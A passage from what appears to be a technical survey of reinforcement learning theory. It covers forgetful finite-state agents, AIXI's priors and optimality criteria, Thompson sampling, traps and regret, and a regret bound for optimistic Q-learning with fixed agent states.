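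The dispute doesn't affect a finite-state agent with a fixed action rule, because the designer chooses the rule by its value from the start and the agent never reconsiders it. The dispute matters for an agent that plans again from its own beliefs. *Remarks on the absentminded driver*, a later paper by Rabinowicz, concludes that even then the agent only appears to be in danger of abandoning its plan.

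### Forgetting without repetition

An agent can want to change its plan even if no state occurs twice. Suppose it sees the result of a fair coin toss. After heads, it can stop and receive 2, or go on. After tails, it must go on. If it goes on, it forgets the result and turns left or right. Turning left yields 3 after heads and 0 after tails, while turning right yields 0 after heads and 4 after tails.

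The best plan is to stop after heads and to turn right after going on, which averages 3. But an agent that has just seen heads would rather go on and turn left, because it would get 3 instead of the 2 it gets for stopping. After going on, it will not remember that it changed the plan, and if it still turns right, it gets nothing.

Piccione and Rubinstein discuss a problem of this type and report Battigalli's answer, which is that an agent cannot pass a new plan to a later state that it would also have reached under the old plan. The agent in the coin example would therefore stop after heads, as planned. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that someone may forget a detailed report and still remember the conclusion drawn from it. But a finite-state agent needs another state to remember that conclusion, so this reply amounts to giving it more memory.

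### A clock in place of chance

A driver with a clock continues at step 1, exits at step 2 and gets the full payoff of 4. One bit of memory would also be enough. More generally, *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) notes that players who know how many actions they have taken never confuse two points on the same path. Each combination of state and step number occurs at most once on a path, so Isbell's argument applies.

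Sinha and Mahajan prove that, in any finite POMDP, an agent with a clock does not need chance, whatever its update rule. One of their examples shows how much a clock can add. An agent moves along an endless row of cells, starting from cell 1. Action 0 is correct in cells 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on, with the gap growing by one each time, and action 1 is correct in all other cells. A correct action gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent one cell to the right. A wrong action gives $-1$ and sends it back to cell 1. The agent sees only the color of its cell, and that color is its state.

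An agent with a clock can be right every time, since the step number then equals the cell number. Without the factor $1-\gamma$, its value is $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 for $\gamma=0.9$. Among policies that use the same rule at every step, one of the best deterministic ones always takes action 0. It is right in cells 1 and 2, wrong in cell 3, and then starts again. Its value is

$$\frac{1+\gamma-\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^3}\approx4.02.$$

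Sinha and Mahajan found by simulation that randomizing hardly improves on this, so chance is not always a good substitute for a clock. A clock cannot replace every kind of memory. It would not help in the coin example, because the agent already knows which step it is at and has forgotten only how the coin landed.

### Why dynamic programming fails

Dynamic programming solves an MDP by finding the best action in each state, given the values of the states that can follow. For an agent with limited memory, a state's value may depend on which histories lead to it, and these depend on what the agent does in other states.

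Suppose an agent chooses left or right twice and does not remember its first choice when it makes the second. It gets 1 for left-left, 2 for right-right and 0 otherwise. Working backward, the designer cannot say which second action is best without knowing the first. Improving one state at a time fails from left-left, because changing either action alone lowers the payoff from 1 to 0. Gradual changes from left-left also fail, because going right with a small probability $\varepsilon$ in both states gives a payoff of $(1-\varepsilon)^2+2\varepsilon^2$, which is less than 1. A history-based agent would match its second choice to its first, so it would see that right is the better start.

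Sinha and Mahajan present a form of dynamic programming that does work, from the designer's point of view. Let $\zeta_t(x,s)$ be the probability that at step $t$ the environment is in hidden state $x$ and the agent is in state $s$. The designer can calculate this without observing anything. At each step, the designer chooses a rule $\pi$ that assigns an action to every agent state, and solves

$$V(\zeta)=\max_\pi\big\{r(\zeta,\pi)+\gamma V(F(\zeta,\pi))\big\},$$

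where $r$ is the expected reward and $F$ gives the next distribution. In the left-right problem, the distribution after left is worth 1 and the one after right is worth 2, so the designer chooses right both times. The function being maximized is convex in $\pi$, and a convex function reaches its maximum at a corner, which here is a deterministic rule. This is how Sinha and Mahajan prove that an agent with a clock needs no chance.

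The solution may prescribe a different rule at each step, and only an agent with a clock can follow it. The best fixed rule is harder to find. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) shows that finding the best randomized plan for a forgetful agent is equivalent to maximizing a polynomial in its action probabilities. If the agent has perfect memory, an algorithm can find the best plan in time polynomial in the size of the decision tree. Tewolde and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard if the agent is forgetful, even when the tree has depth three and the agent has a single state. Gradient methods can find a plan that passes the test of Aumann and colleagues, but left-left also passes it.

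### When the environment writes the memory

So far, the agent has forgotten things in a way that its designer chose. The environment cannot overwrite AIXI or its memory, which is why *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) leaves the agent's program intact but lets the environment rewrite its memory. In this model, the environment's output becomes the agent's next memory, whereas a finite-state agent updates its memory by its own rule.

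They prove that in some environments every deterministic agent then does badly. In their example, the environment replaces the agent's memory after each step with its latest percept, a reward of 0 or 1. The first two rewards are 0. From the third step on, the agent gets 1 if its action differs from its second action, and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent has the same memory at step 3 as at step 2, so it repeats its action and gets 0. This leaves its memory unchanged, so the same thing happens at every later step and its average reward stays at 0.

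An agent that chooses uniformly among $|\mathcal A|$ actions differs from its second action with probability $1-1/|\mathcal A|$, so that is its average reward. Orseau and Ring give the figure as $1/|\mathcal A|$, which is correct only when there are two actions. An agent can do better by choosing less evenly. Suppose it always goes right after a reward of 1, and after a reward of 0 goes left with probability 0.99 and right otherwise. Its second action is almost certainly left. If so, it eventually goes right, gets a reward of 1 and keeps going right, so its expected long-run average is above 0.99. A deterministic agent with a clock that the environment cannot alter can average 1 by going left at step 2 and right ever after.

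Orseau and Ring also ask whether an agent with unlimited computing power could tell that its memory is false. They call a remembered history true if it has one entry for every step so far and has grown only by adding entries at the end, and counterfeit otherwise. Their first theorem is that an agent can detect some counterfeits. A deterministic agent can recalculate what it would have done at each step, and if the history contains a different action, someone has altered it.

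Their second theorem is that an environment can keep altering the memory without failing this check. For example, it can let the history grow by ten steps, delete the last five and change the final remaining observation. Every action still in the record is one the agent really took before the altered observation, so the check finds nothing. The environment can repeat this forever, and the number of alterations grows in proportion to time.

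A trustworthy clock would expose this trick, because the record is too short. Orseau and Ring therefore consider false records of the right length. They argue, but do not prove, that an environment can still deceive a reward-seeking agent such as AIXI infinitely often. In some simple environments, the agent eventually stops exploring and becomes predictable. An environment could then work out what the agent would have done in two such environments and switch the agent's memory back and forth between the two histories. Orseau and Ring make the same argument for an agent that seeks only to predict correctly.

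Orseau and Ring expect a knowledge-seeking agent to be harder to deceive, and argue that an environment can alter its memory only finitely often without detection. If the agent's actions were predictable, two environments could differ only in how they respond to an action it never takes, and it would never learn which one it was in. That would contradict an earlier theorem about such agents. But they acknowledge a gap in the argument, since an environment might be able to turn a real history into a consistent false one without predicting any actions.

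These results concern corrupted memory rather than too little memory. A finite-state agent's state may fit many pasts, but the true one is always among them, and the designer knows which pasts the agent confuses. An agent in Orseau and Ring's model can have a complete, detailed record of events that never happened. The two remedies also conflict. Random actions protect an agent from the environment that resets its memory, but they make it harder to check a record by recalculating past actions. Orseau and Ring leave open how a randomizing agent could verify its own history.

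## Learning guarantees in an unknown environment

An agent that does not know its environment must learn about it while collecting rewards, so no agent can act optimally from the first step in every environment. Researchers have therefore proposed several weaker standards. AIXI meets two of them over the class of all computable environments, but one depends on AIXI's initial weights and every policy meets the other. Some other history-based agents meet the more useful standard of acting optimally in the long run. No finite-state agent can do this in all computable environments, or even in all finite-state ones, but it becomes possible if the designer has a finite list of deterministic candidate environments.

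### Bayes optimality and bad priors

A policy is Bayes-optimal if it has the highest possible value in the mixture $\xi$. At the start, this value is a weighted sum over the class:

$$V^\pi_\xi=\sum_\nu w_\nu V^\pi_\nu.$$

AIXI is Bayes-optimal by definition. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed essentially the same sum as a measure of an agent's intelligence.

A memory limit reduces performance only slightly by this standard, because a lookup table for the first steps again obtains almost all of the discounted value. Leike and Hutter use such tables to show that computable policies can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score.

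However, the result depends on the initial weights, known as the prior, which depend on the choice of universal computer. That choice changes Solomonoff's error bound only by a constant, but Leike and Hutter proved that no similar guarantee holds for AIXI. They constructed a "dogmatic prior" that can make AIXI imitate any computable policy $\pi$, as long as AIXI expects $\pi$ to earn more than a tiny reward.

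Let $\nu$ be an environment that produces percepts exactly as $\xi$ does while the agent follows $\pi$, but gives reward 0 forever once the agent departs from it. For a small number $\varepsilon$, the new mixture is

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

Every environment in AIXI's class still has positive weight. While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ give each percept the same probability, so their weights stay at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. Any other action earns nothing in $\nu$, so its value in the mixture is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. AIXI therefore keeps following $\pi$ as long as the value of $\pi$ in $\xi$ exceeds $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\nu$ has a weight of 99 percent, and AIXI never tests whether deviating from $\pi$ earns nothing if the value of $\pi$ in $\xi$ stays above 0.01.

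Suppose a left lever always gives a reward of 1/2, a right lever always gives a reward of 1, and $\pi$ always pulls left. For a small enough $\varepsilon$, AIXI then pulls left forever, like an agent with a single state. Solomonoff's predictor cannot get stuck in this way because it observes the next bit whatever it predicted, whereas AIXI observes only the results of the actions it takes.

Leike and Hutter also constructed a prior for agents that care only about their first $m$ steps. Each program starts with $m$ extra bits, which determine whether the computer swaps the agent's two actions at each step. The actions make no difference on average over all strings of extra bits, so every policy is Bayes-optimal.

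*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes a third bad prior, which disables AIXItl. The prior's universal computer would produce impossibly high values if a search for a contradiction in AIXItl's proof system ever succeeded. The search never succeeds if the system is consistent, but by Gödel's theorem the system cannot prove its own consistency. The system therefore cannot verify any program's estimate, so AIXItl has no program to follow.

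### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and better in at least one. AIXI has this property, since any policy that beat it in this way would have a higher weighted sum. Pareto optimality, unlike Bayes optimality, is defined without weights. But Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

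To prove that one deterministic policy $\tilde\pi$ cannot dominate another, $\pi$, take the first history after which they choose different actions. Consider an environment that reproduces the percepts of that history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes the action that $\pi$ would take, and 0 forever otherwise. In this environment $\pi$ does better than $\tilde\pi$, so $\tilde\pi$ does not dominate $\pi$.

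Leike points out that this environment needs only finitely many states. Pareto optimality therefore remains an inadequate standard when the class is restricted to finite-state environments, because an agent that repeats the same action forever still meets it.

### Acting optimally in the long run

Asymptotic optimality depends on the gap between the best possible value and the agent's value. Let $\mu$ be the true environment and

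$$\Delta_t=V^*_\mu(h)-V^\pi_\mu(h),$$

where $h$ is the agent's own history before step $t$. The main versions require the following in every environment of the class:

| Version | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Strong | $\Delta_t$ tends to zero with probability 1 |
| In mean | The expected value of $\Delta_t$ tends to zero |
| Weak | The average of $\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_n$ tends to zero with probability 1 |

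The strong version implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other. In one of Leike's examples, one lever gives a reward of 1 and another gives a reward of 0. If an agent pulls the zero-reward lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the gap is at least $1-\gamma$ at each of these steps, so it does not converge to zero. But the mistakes become so rare that the average gap does converge to zero.

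AIXI does not achieve even the weak version over all computable environments, whatever its prior. Laurent Orseau proved this by showing that AIXI can stop exploring too soon. In Leike's version of the proof, one action always pays 1/2 and the other starts a stretch without reward. A stretch that begins at step $t$ is long enough to reduce the value to at most $1/t$. With $\gamma=0.9$, a stretch that begins at step 100 lasts 44 steps.

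If AIXI explored these stretches infinitely often, its estimate of its own value would be close to zero at the start of late stretches, because that estimate becomes accurate on its own history. But the true environment is deterministic, so its weight in the mixture never falls below its initial value $w$. The safe action is therefore always worth at least $w/2$ in the mixture, and AIXI would prefer it to exploring. This is a contradiction, so AIXI must stop exploring after some step $T$. In an environment that is identical up to $T$ but where the other action later leads to reward 1, AIXI never discovers that reward, and the gap stays at 1/2.

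### When Bayesian agents do succeed

Hutter had proved a positive result, known as the self-optimizing theorem. Suppose a single policy $\tilde\pi$ approaches the optimal value in every environment of the class, on the histories that the Bayesian agent encounters. Then the Bayesian agent also approaches the optimal value. The proof uses the inequality

$$w_\mu(h)\big[V^*_\mu(h)-V^{\pi^*_\xi}_\mu(h)\big]\;\leq\;\sum_\nu w_\nu(h)\big[V^*_\nu(h)-V^{\tilde\pi}_\nu(h)\big].$$

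The left side is one term of the Bayesian agent's weighted total gap. The Bayesian agent minimizes this total, so the total for $\tilde\pi$ on the right is at least as large. The right side tends to zero by assumption. The weight of the true environment stays above some positive number with probability 1, so the bracket on the left also tends to zero.

Leike warns that readers have often misunderstood the condition on histories. A policy that explores well usually succeeds on histories it produced itself, but the condition requires it to succeed when it takes over from an agent that may have explored very little.

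Hutter applied the theorem to finite MDPs in which the agent keeps returning to every state, provided that the agent's planning horizon grows over time. The policy $\tilde\pi$ can then ignore the past and explore everything again. Exploring again takes a roughly fixed number of steps, which eventually becomes a negligible part of the horizon. With a constant $\gamma$, the horizon does not grow, and a dogmatic prior can lock the agent into a bad policy even in these MDPs.

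### How other agents keep exploring

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal over all computable environments, for any computable discount function. The argument is simple when the discount factor $\gamma$ is constant. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 1/2 and the other gives 0. Each time the agent pulls the bad lever, its value is at least $(1-\gamma)/2$ below the optimal value, so a strongly asymptotically optimal deterministic agent must stop pulling it after some step $T$. In a second environment, identical except that the bad lever gives 1 after step $T$, the same agent never pulls that lever after $T$ and so remains suboptimal.

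A randomizing agent can avoid this problem. If it explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, its expected loss from exploration at step $t$ tends to zero. But the probabilities $1/t$ sum to infinity, so the agent still explores infinitely often if it makes these choices independently.

Lattimore and Hutter built an agent that is weakly asymptotically optimal over all deterministic computable environments when the discount factor $\gamma$ is constant. At step $t$, the agent starts a burst of random actions with probability $1/t$ and continues it for about $\ln t$ steps. Otherwise it acts optimally for the first environment on a fixed list that is consistent with its history. In a million steps, it starts about 14 bursts on average, each lasting at most about 14 steps. The bursts must grow longer because some environments reveal a better reward only after a sequence of correct actions.

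Thompson sampling explores without separate bursts. William Thompson proposed it in 1933 for choosing between treatments of unknown quality. In the version for general environments by Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, the agent repeats two steps:

1. Draw one environment at random, using the current Bayesian weights as probabilities.
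2. Follow the optimal policy for that environment for one effective horizon.

The tolerance that defines the effective horizon shrinks over time, so the agent follows each policy for longer and longer. Leike and colleagues proved that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class of environments, including stochastic ones, that contains the true environment.

Leike explains the idea by considering which environment the agent might draw. If the drawn environment predicts more reward than the agent can really get, the agent follows that environment's policy, receives less than predicted, and reduces the environment's weight. If the environment predicts too little, the agent may learn nothing from following its policy. But the true environment always keeps some weight, so the agent sometimes draws it or one with an equally good policy. The agent then earns more than the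 pessimistic environment predicted and reduces that environment's weight. The full proof for stochastic environments uses a different argument, because an unexpected reward may just be luck.

This exploration can lose a lot of reward. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 0.99, one of 100 other levers gives 1, and the rest give nothing. A Bayesian agent that considers the 100 levers equally likely to be the best one always pulls the 0.99 lever. Thompson sampling tries about 50 levers before it finds the one that gives 1, which improves the reward by only 0.01 per step. With $\gamma=0.9$, that improvement can never make up for the reward lost during the search.

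Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal. In a counterexample by Leike, the agent needs two exploratory steps in a row to test a possibility. After the first step, the best policy is to turn back, but the agent continues with the policy it has drawn. With $\gamma=0.9$, its value therefore falls at least 0.045 below the optimal value infinitely often.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) solved this problem in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* with an agent called Inq. At each step, Inq starts or continues an exploration with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. Its prior leaves only a finite amount of information to gain, so the probability of exploring tends to zero. Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal over all computable environments, including stochastic ones, if its horizon stays bounded. Cohen and colleagues call Thompson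 sampling weakly asymptotically optimal, but Leike proved only that it is asymptotically optimal in mean and left the weak version open.

### What AIQI adds

Unlike these agents, Kim and Lee's agent AIQI uses no model of the environment. For each action, it predicts its own discounted reward, rounded to one of finitely many levels. It takes the action with the highest prediction, except that with a fixed probability $\tau$ it chooses an action at random.

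The agent cannot check a prediction until it has collected the rewards. AIQI therefore uses a set of predictors that take turns, so that each receives the result of its last prediction before making another. Kim and Lee proved that, with suitable settings, the gap eventually stays at or below any chosen $\varepsilon$ with probability 1. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, their conditions allow at most one random choice per 1,000 steps on average. They also require at least 1,000 reward levels, a 66-step horizon and at least 104 predictors.

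The random choices give every short sequence of actions a positive probability. Accurate predictions about the agent's own behavior then also become accurate for the alternatives, which lets the proof compare AIQI with the optimal policy. But with two actions and these settings, the proof uses sequences of 39 actions, whose guaranteed probability is only about $2\times10^{-129}$, so the theorem gives no useful estimate of how long learning takes.

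The result also depends on a "grain of truth" assumption. Each predictor is a mixture of hypotheses about future rewards, and one of these hypotheses must be exactly right. The assumption is partly circular because the rewards depend on AIQI's actions, which depend on its predictions. Kim and Lee satisfy it with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device.

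AIQI does not have AIXI's self-optimizing property. If another policy produced the history, AIQI may learn which action is best when that policy chooses the later actions, which may not be the best action for an agent that acts optimally afterwards. Kim and Lee used their proof method to repair an earlier result about Self-AIXI, an agent that models both the environment and its own behavior. Adding random exploration let them drop the strong assumptions of the original proof.

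### Why no finite-state agent can learn every environment

In the guessing game with the binary counting sequence, every finite-state agent averages a reward of 1/2, while the best policy averages 1. Discounted values average out to the same figures, because the reward at step $s\leq n$ enters the sum of the values at steps $1,\dots,n$ with total weight

$$(1-\gamma)(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{s-1})=1-\gamma^s.$$

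For most steps this is almost 1, and the rewards after step $n$ add only a bounded amount. The expected average gap therefore tends to 1/2. Since the game is computable, no finite-state agent is even weakly asymptotically optimal over all computable environments.

The counting sequence needs infinitely many environment states, but for every finite-state agent, some finite environment also defeats it. The construction is the same as for finite-state predictors. The environment has as many states as the agent, so it can track the agent's state and reward only the action the agent is least likely to take in that state. Lattimore and Hutter used the same idea to prove that no computable deterministic policy is weakly asymptotically optimal over all computable environments.

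For example, the agent that starts on the left lever and switches after every zero reward gets no reward if the rewarded lever alternates right, left, right, left. Randomizing actions helps only partly, because with $|\mathcal A|$ actions the agent gets an average reward of at most $1/|\mathcal A|$ per step, so the expected gap is at least 1/2.

A program with growing memory can learn the whole class of deterministic finite-state environments with rational rewards. Lattimore and Hutter note that their exploring agent is computable, given random bits, if a program can list and run every environment in the class. A program can do so for this class, so the agent is weakly asymptotically optimal over it, while every finite-state agent fails in at least one of its environments.

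### Learning from a finite list of deterministic candidates

The guarantee holds again if the designer knows a finite list of deterministic finite-state environments that includes the true one. A mixture of such environments has only finitely many classes of histories, so a Bayesian agent only has to store which candidates are still consistent with its history and which state each of them is in. The agent can then calculate each remaining candidate's current weight, which is its initial weight divided by the total initial weight of all remaining candidates.

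Suppose a left lever always pays 1/2. The right lever follows one of three patterns, each of which repeats forever:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Candidate B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Candidate C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent sees only the reward for the lever it pulls. The candidate environments A, B and C have one, two and three states respectively. Each candidate is either ruled out or in one of its states, which gives $2\cdot3\cdot4=24$ combinations. The combination in which all three are ruled out cannot occur, so 23 states are enough for exact Bayesian learning, however the agent behaves.

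If the candidates are equally likely and $\gamma=0.9$, the Bayes-optimal agent pulls left at step 1 and right at step 2. A reward of 1 at step 2 proves that B is true, and the agent then pulls right on even steps and left on odd ones, for an average reward of 3/4. After a reward of 0, it pulls right again at step 3. A reward of 1 at step 3 proves C, where the best average reward is 2/3, and a reward of 0 proves A, where it is 1/2. This policy needs only nine agent states, one for each of the first three steps and six for the states of the candidates.

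Exact Bayesian learning does not guarantee enough exploration. If A has an initial weight of 0.98 and the others have 0.01 each, the agent expects to lose more than it gains by testing the right lever. It therefore pulls left forever and averages 1/2, even if B is true.

A finite-state agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal on a finite list of candidate environments, without randomizing, if it tests the candidates whether or not it expects the tests to increase its reward. As long as two remaining candidates can still make different predictions, the agent follows the shortest sequence of actions that distinguishes a pair of them. If each candidate has at most $N$ states, this takes at most $2N-1$ steps and rules out at least one candidate. With $k$ candidates, the agent finishes testing within $(k-1)(2N-1)$ steps. The remaining candidates then agree about everything that can still happen,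 so the agent can act exactly optimally from then on.

The tests need no memory beyond a record of the remaining candidates and their current states, because these determine the next action. But the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of candidates. Ten candidates with ten states each allow about 26 billion combinations, so the agent needs 35 bits of memory, even though the tests take at most 171 steps.

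This method fails for stochastic candidates, because a percept can change how likely each candidate is without ruling any of them out. On the two-lever machine, every finite-state agent has a positive long-run loss by Cover and Hellman's bound, so none is even weakly asymptotically optimal on that list of two candidates.

### Traps and the loss of recurrence

Learning the truth may not help an agent that has already made an irreversible mistake. Suppose there are two candidate environments. In the first, going left at the first step gives reward 1 forever and going right gives reward 0 forever, and in the second these rewards are swapped. After one step the agent knows which environment it is in, but it may be stuck with reward 0.

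This agent satisfies every version of asymptotic optimality, because the best policy from its position also earns 0. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) makes this point about traps in general. Lattimore and Hutter say the problem seems unavoidable when an agent learns in an environment where it cannot recover.

Regret does include the loss from the mistake. It is the total reward that the best policy for the true environment would have earned in $m$ steps, minus the agent's expected total reward over those steps. In the example, an agent that always goes left has a regret of 0 in one candidate and $m$ in the other. No agent's regret grows more slowly than $m$ in both candidates.

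Standard guarantees for finite MDPs exclude such traps. Leike cites an algorithm whose regret after $t$ steps is of order $dS\sqrt{At}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. The diameter $d$ is the average number of steps the agent needs to get between the two states that are hardest to connect. If the agent cannot leave some state, $d$ is infinite and the bound is useless. The algorithm learns by returning to states and trying their actions again. An agent that treats its whole history as its state cannot do this, because the history grows at every step and never repeats.

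The general theory replaces the requirement of repeated visits with the requirement that the true environment belong to a countable class and have positive initial weight, so that every percept is evidence about it. The agent must also keep exploring for whole effective horizons, because otherwise it could miss a reward that takes many steps to reach.

Low regret requires a further condition, which Leike and colleagues call recoverability. The expected optimal value after $t-1$ steps of any policy must approach the expected optimal value after $t-1$ steps of the best policy:

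$$\sup_\pi\Big|\mathbb E^{\pi^*_\mu}_\mu\big[V^*_\mu(h)\big]-\mathbb E^{\pi}_\mu\big[V^*_\mu(h)\big]\Big|\to0.$$

Here $h$ is the history before step $t$. If the environment is recoverable and the discounting meets mild conditions, any agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean has regret that grows more slowly than $m$. Thompson sampling is one such agent.

With a constant $\gamma$, recoverability is a very strong condition. Suppose a mistake moves the agent ten steps away from a place where it earns 1 per step. With $\gamma=0.9$ and no reward on the way back, its value falls from 1 to 0.35, and this loss is the same at step 1,000,000 as at step 10. So the environment fails the condition even though the agent can always return.

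If the horizon grows, a delay of ten steps eventually matters very little. The horizon grows, for example, when the reward at step $t$ has weight $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$. To cover 99 percent of the remaining weight, the agent has to look about 940 steps ahead at step 10,000 and about 9,200 at step 1,000,000. But its best action can then depend on the step number, which a finite-state agent cannot track forever.

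A finite-state agent keeps returning to its own states, but the environment may have changed in the meantime. Trying an action again in the same agent state may therefore not repeat the earlier experiment. In the guessing game, every finite-state agent returns infinitely often to some state in which the correct guess keeps changing.

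## Learning with a fixed set of agent states

No finite-state agent can learn to act optimally in every environment, but a designer can set a lower goal. If the designer fixes a finite set of states and the rule that updates them, the agent only has to learn which action to take in each state. It can then do nearly as well in the long run as those states allow, even in a very complicated environment, although the learning still requires memory that grows with time.

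### Situation, knowledge and clock

*Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) divides everything an agent stores into three parts. The aleatoric state describes the agent's present situation, the epistemic state holds what the agent has learned about the environment, and the algorithmic state holds items such as a clock reading or random numbers. In the paper's agent, the aleatoric state has $N$ possible values and is given by a fixed, updatable feature map $\phi$.

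In one example, an agent runs a service station with room for one customer. Each customer pays \$1 on arrival. Slow service is free and finishes with probability 1/2 at each step, while fast service costs \$0.50 per step and always finishes in one step. If any of the last 12 customers had to wait longer than one step, new customers rarely come. The aleatoric state records only whether a customer is present.

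Fast service at every step earns \$0.50 per step on average, and slow service earns about \$0.09. But an agent that occasionally tries fast service loses money, because a few fast services do not repair the station's reputation. Dong and colleagues show that agents that estimate the benefit of small changes therefore stay with slow service. Their own agent did better than slow service in simulations, although its two aleatoric states do not record past service times.

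### Optimistic Q-learning

The agent uses a version of Q-learning, a method that estimates action values directly from experience. It stores a number $q(s,a)$ for each aleatoric state and action, and takes the action with the highest number. After a reward $r$ and a move to state $s'$, it changes the number for the action it took:

$$q(s,a)\leftarrow q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}q(s',a')+\frac{\beta}{\sqrt n}-q(s,a)\Big].$$

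Here $n$ is the number of times the agent has taken $a$ in $s$. The step size is $\alpha=(1+2H)/(n+2H)$, where $H=1/(1-\gamma)$ is the planning horizon, so the first update replaces the old value completely and later updates change it less and less.

The term $\beta/\sqrt n$ is a bonus for actions that the agent has seldom tried. The estimates also start at the highest possible value, $H$, and never exceed it. An unfamiliar action therefore looks better than it probably is. If the agent takes it, either the reward is good or the estimate falls, so the agent needs no separate random exploration.

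Because the goal is a high average reward over an endless run, the discount factor $\gamma$ has to approach 1. The agent raises it at steps 20, 40, 80 and so on, each time setting the horizon $H$ to the fifth root of the step number. After a million steps it plans only about 15 steps ahead, with $\gamma\approx0.93$. At each change it adds the increase in $H$ to every estimate to keep them optimistic, and resets the counts so that the next try of each action overwrites the earlier estimate. Dong and colleagues chose these resets to simplify the proof. The successful simulations used smoother schedules, and the agent took far longer to improve with the original schedules.

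### The regret bound

Let $\lambda_\pi$ be the long-run average reward of a policy $\pi$. Its averaging time $\tau_\pi$ is the smallest number such that, after any history and for any $T$, the expected average reward over the next $T$ steps is within $\tau_\pi/T$ of $\lambda_\pi$. If a policy alternates between rewards of 1 and 0, $\tau_\pi$ is 1/2. If it alternates between a thousand steps of reward 1 and a thousand steps of reward 0, $\tau_\pi$ is 500, because the average over a short period can be far from $\lambda_\pi$.

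Here regret is $T\lambda_\pi$ minus the agent's expected total reward in $T$ steps. For every policy $\pi$, including history-based ones, Dong and colleagues prove that the regret is at most

$$\Big(120\sqrt{N|\mathcal A|\ln(2T^2)}+5\tau_\pi\Big)T^{4/5}+3\bar\Delta\,T+\big(54N|\mathcal A|+18\ln T\big)T^{1/5}+2\tau_\pi^5.$$

The distortion $\bar\Delta$ measures how much the aleatoric states blur the action values. All other terms become negligible per step as $T$ grows.

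The number of environment states does not appear in the bound because the agent estimates only $N|\mathcal A|$ numbers. The samples come from different histories, but the random errors in the estimates still average out. Each error has mean zero given the history at that moment, so a standard concentration inequality applies. The bonuses shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, and the sum of $1/\sqrt n$ over $T$ steps is at most $2\sqrt{N|\mathcal A|T}$.

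The exponent 4/5 comes from the choice of horizon. With a fixed horizon $H$, learning errors contribute regret of order $H^{3/2}\sqrt T$, and the limited horizon contributes $\tau_\pi T/H$. Setting $H=T^{1/5}$ makes both of order $T^{4/5}$. The term $2\tau_\pi^5$ covers the early period when the horizon is still shorter than the averaging time. For $\tau_\pi=500$, this term is about $6\times10^{13}$.

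Dong and colleagues acknowledge that bounds of this kind are very weak as predictions. With two aleatoric states and two actions, the first term alone exceeds the largest possible regret until about $10^{17}$ steps, but the simulated agent learned much faster.

The bound can also depend on the environment's complexity through its other quantities. If the environment has a trap, such as a first action that fixes every later reward, no policy has the same long-run average reward after every history, so every averaging time is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. In the guessing game with the binary counting sequence, the best policy has an averaging time of zero, but every finite set of aleatoric states has a distortion of 1.

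### Distortion

For a given $\gamma$, the distortion is the largest difference in optimal action value between two histories with the same aleatoric state:

$$\Delta_\gamma=\max_{s,a}\Big(\sup_{h:\,\phi(h)=s}Q^*_\gamma(h,a)-\inf_{h:\,\phi(h)=s}Q^*_\gamma(h,a)\Big).$$

Values again omit the factor $1-\gamma$. The quantity $\bar\Delta$ in the bound is the largest distortion over all horizons of at least $\tau_\pi$.

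In an example from Dong and colleagues, an action earns 1 if it differs from the previous action and 0 if it repeats it. The environment has two states, one for each previous action, but the agent has a single aleatoric state. Switching has value $1/(1-\gamma)$ and repeating has value $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Each action is a switch after some histories and a repetition after others, so the distortion is

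$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}=1.$$

If the aleatoric state records the previous action, the distortion is zero.

Dong and colleagues conclude that an agent with a single aleatoric state loses a reward of 1 per step here, but they consider only deterministic policies. A policy that tosses a coin at each step earns 1/2. Their conclusion that the loss can be as large as the distortion still holds in the limit of many actions. If the environment rewards $K$ actions in a fixed rotation, the distortion is again 1, and no policy that chooses actions with fixed probabilities earns more than $1/K$.

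The best policy based on aleatoric states never loses more than $\bar\Delta$ per step compared with the best history-based policy. The learning agent can lose another $3\bar\Delta$, so if the best policy based on aleatoric states has a finite averaging time, the permanent loss is at most $4\bar\Delta$. With rewards between 0 and 1, this guarantee is useful only if the distortion is below 1/4. It is nevertheless much better than for some standard planning methods, which can lose the distortion multiplied by an averaging time even when they know the environment. (Hutter's bound for the surrogate MDP, expressed as a loss per step, also grows with the horizon.)

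Distortion has to be small at every long horizon because a grouping can have small distortion at one discount factor by accident. In Hutter's four-observation process, the values within each of the two groups are exactly equal at $\gamma=1/2$. With the same rewards and $\gamma=0.9$, they differ by 0.07, and the difference approaches 1/12 as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

### The memory that still grows

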